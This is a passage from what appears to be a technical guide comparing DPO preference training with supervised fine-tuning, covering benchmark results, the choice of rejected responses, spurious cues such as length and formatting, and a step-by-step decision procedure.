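| Best / low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best / medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best / high | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High / worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium / worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low / worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen responses from low to best added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected ones from high to worst added 2.9. In a further test, widening the quality gap by replacing only the rejected responses added just 0.8 to 1.4 points. Results on the other benchmarks were less consistent, and on Open Assistant 2 the low/worst pairs lowered the IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.5.

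Pan and colleagues also studied DPO with fixed chosen responses and rejected ones sampled afresh from the model during training. The average of ∇ log π(y) over a model's own responses is zero, so these rejected responses contribute nothing on average as long as all records have equal weight. For small β the weights stay nearly equal, and DPO approximately minimises

−(average log π(y_w)) + (β/2) KL(π ‖ π_ref),

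which is the loss on chosen responses plus a weak penalty. Their results agree. On UltraFeedback, continued fine-tuning on the best responses reached 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and this online form of DPO 37.6. On Open Assistant 2 the scores were 18.7 and 19.0. Sampling rejected responses from the current model is therefore an expensive way to get almost the same result.

### Comparing the chosen responses with the trained model

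The studies mostly agree once we account for how the chosen responses compare with what the trained model would have written. When Pan and colleagues fine-tuned only on the best of five responses, the AlpacaEval score nearly tripled on UltraFeedback. When Geng and colleagues removed all responses from models as good as the ones they trained, fine-tuning did harm. Pan and colleagues did not fine-tune on their low-quality chosen responses, which would have been the closest test of the disagreement.

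Their formula even predicts that weak pairs can help. Suppose a developer trains the better model from the example, using chosen responses from the example's sampler and rejected responses from an even weaker model with shares of 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. C makes up only 10% of the chosen responses, but it is 2.5 times as common among them as among the rejected ones. At β = 1, DPO would raise the trained model's share of C from 50% to 64%, while fine-tuning on the same chosen responses would lower it to 10%. The earlier lower bound on the win rate does not rule out this drop, because it starts from the sampler and can rise while a better model gets worse.

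Fine-tuning on the chosen responses can improve a model on some benchmarks and make it worse on others. The Open Assistant 2 run that raised the AlpacaEval score to 18.7 also lowered MMLU from 62.1 to 60.4 and IFEval from 74.3 to 71.5. The chosen responses were good examples of helpful chat but poor examples of following exact instructions.

Two disagreements remain. *Olmo 3* found that imitating a higher-scoring model did harm, so comparing benchmark scores is not a sufficient test of whether imitation will help. Geng and colleagues found that, above their quality threshold, the gap between chosen and rejected responses mattered most, while Pan and colleagues found that it mattered little when the chosen responses stayed the same. The two groups emphasised different benchmarks and constructed their gaps differently, but no experiment shows which difference explains the conflicting results.

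### Adding a likelihood term to the preference loss

DPO only compares the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses, so both can fall. Suppose both responses start with a probability of 0.10. If training lowers the chosen one to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.001, the loss improves, although the model now gives the chosen response half as often. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may not occur in the data. Both likelihoods are most likely to fall when the two responses share text.

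A combined loss adds −λ log π(y_w) to the preference loss, where λ sets the weight of the added term. This term penalises any fall in the chosen response's likelihood. It should also limit runaway behaviour, since a model that turns every word into a heading would give almost no probability to a chosen response with three headings.

*GroupDPO* (2026), which trains on several responses per prompt at once, shows how much a likelihood term can matter. One experiment applied the method to a supervised Olmo 3 7B checkpoint with groups of eight responses. At β = 2 without the term, the average mathematics score fell from 38.2 early in the run to 0.0 at the end. With the term added at λ = 1, the final score was 46.5. At β = 10, also with the term, it was 50.4. The term prevented a collapse at β = 2, but this doesn't show that a stable run needs it.

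The term also brings back imitation of the dataset. By the earlier calculation, the first step on the combined loss is λ times the imitation part plus (β + λ) times the preference part. With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, this is almost the same as fine-tuning on chosen responses. For the better model in the example, the first step raises C's score only if β is more than about 5.3 times λ. These weights apply to the log-likelihood of the whole response. If the software divides the likelihood term by the number of tokens but not the DPO term, the imitation part is weaker by that factor.

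A likelihood term is therefore useful when the chosen responses are worth imitating, but when they are weak, it reintroduces the harm that DPO was meant to avoid.

### Choosing the rejected responses

Developers who have good chosen responses often use the model's own failures as the rejected ones. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, found that this can be worse than using no rejected responses. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on GPT-4o coding solutions that had passed tests. They then took 24,248 new prompts with similarly tested solutions and either continued fine-tuning or ran DPO with incorrect answers from various sources as the rejected responses. The table shows the percentage of held-out problems solved, averaged over four attempts.

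| Trained model | Before this stage | Chosen only | DPO, rejects from the best smaller model | DPO, the model's own rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 58.5 | 52.7 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 62.6 | 58.2 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 65.5 | 63.1 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 67.5 | 65.1 |

The results in that column are slightly too high because they picked the best smaller model after seeing the results, but training with rejects from any of the smaller models they tried beat fine-tuning on chosen responses alone. Generating these rejects also took at most about half as much computation as generating them with the original model of the same size as the one being trained. In mathematics, training with rejects from smaller Qwen models beat continued fine-tuning in 13 of 14 settings on one benchmark and 12 of 14 on another.

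Pan and colleagues, who found that sampling rejects from the current model is nearly the same as fine-tuning, drew fresh responses of any quality. Cai and colleagues, who got a poor result with a model's own failures, fixed the rejects in advance and kept only incorrect ones. This difference could explain why the findings seem to conflict. Some of the incorrect responses shared most of their code with a correct solution, so lowering their likelihood may also lower the likelihood of the correct solution.

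Several controls support this explanation. At 14B and above, replacing the rejects with gibberish of equal length gave almost the same result as fine-tuning on chosen responses. Real code from the wrong prompt did better than gibberish at every size, even with its tokens in random order. For the 14B model, Cai and colleagues generated eight incorrect answers per prompt and varied which one they used as the reject. When a 1.5B model generated the answers, rejects that were unlikely under the reference model gave 63.1%, and likely ones gave 61.9%. Useful rejects thus seem to resemble real attempts at the task without being close to what the trained model already writes.

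Using one fixed model for all the chosen responses and another for all the rejected ones has a different risk. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that any difference in style between the two models then predicts the label. If a fraction p of the chosen responses and q of the rejected ones have some feature, the feature alone identifies the chosen response with accuracy ½ + ½|p − q|, and more data does not reduce that accuracy.

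Suppose the larger model, which wrote the chosen responses, uses bullet points in 90% of answers and the smaller one in 30%. The presence or absence of bullet points then predicts a response's label 80% of the time. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses would teach a model to use bullet points in 90% of answers. If bullet points were the only difference and the model used them half the time before training, DPO's optimum would use them in about 95% of answers at β = 1 and in nearly all at β = 0.1.

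When Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on pairs drawn from many models and ranked by a judge, its average over four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points. Training on pairs from two fixed models changed that score by −0.14 points on average. In the pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen response was longer 82% of the time. They attribute the poor results to cues such as length, but could not remove all of these cues and retrain. Drawing responses from nine models without a judge improved the average for three of four trained models, which fits their explanation. This recovered only part of the difference between the two kinds of data, so the judge probably mattered too.

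Labels based on model size can also be wrong. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) found that, among reasoning pairs where just one response exactly matched the known answer, the labels were right only about two thirds of the time. In one case, training a Qwen3-8B model to prefer a 7B search model's responses to those of the 3B version lowered its score on MuSiQue, a question-answering benchmark, by 1.3 points.

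However, a model can learn more from pairs than which answers are correct. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained an 8B model on mathematics pairs generated by a 4B model. The 8B model's score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% for every combination of correct and incorrect answers, even when incorrect answers were preferred to correct ones. Some of the gain must therefore come from other differences between the responses or from DPO training in general.

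Sometimes the rejected response adds no information. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Because the task has only two labels, the preferred response already determines the rejected one. Accuracy was 89.9% with supervised fine-tuning, 89.5% with DPO and 90.1% with both in sequence, each from a single run.

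### A decision procedure

1. Sample one response from the model to each of about 500 prompts in the dataset, and have the intended judge compare it with the chosen response. The chosen responses are draws from the fine-tuning target, so if the model wins more than half the time, that target is worse than the model by the judge's standard. The better model in the example would win 63%.

2. If the chosen responses win clearly, try a short fine-tuning run on them and test it on the judge's comparisons and on separate benchmarks. *Olmo 3* shows why the trial is necessary even when a stronger model wrote the responses. If the run does well and the remaining gain would not justify more work, stop there.

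3. If the chosen responses lose or the trial does harm, consider DPO on the pairs. Check first that the difference between chosen and rejected responses is one the model should exaggerate. Length, formatting and the identity of the source should predict the label as little as possible. If the chosen responses are far worse than the model's own, get better data instead.

4. If there are good chosen responses but no rejected ones, generate them with several smaller models and confirm that they are worse. The model's own near misses are a poor default.

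5. During DPO, save checkpoints often and read samples from them. Track response length, formatting and the likelihood of the chosen responses, and stop when the benchmarks start to fall. Add a likelihood term if the chosen likelihood collapses, but only if the chosen responses passed the first two checks.
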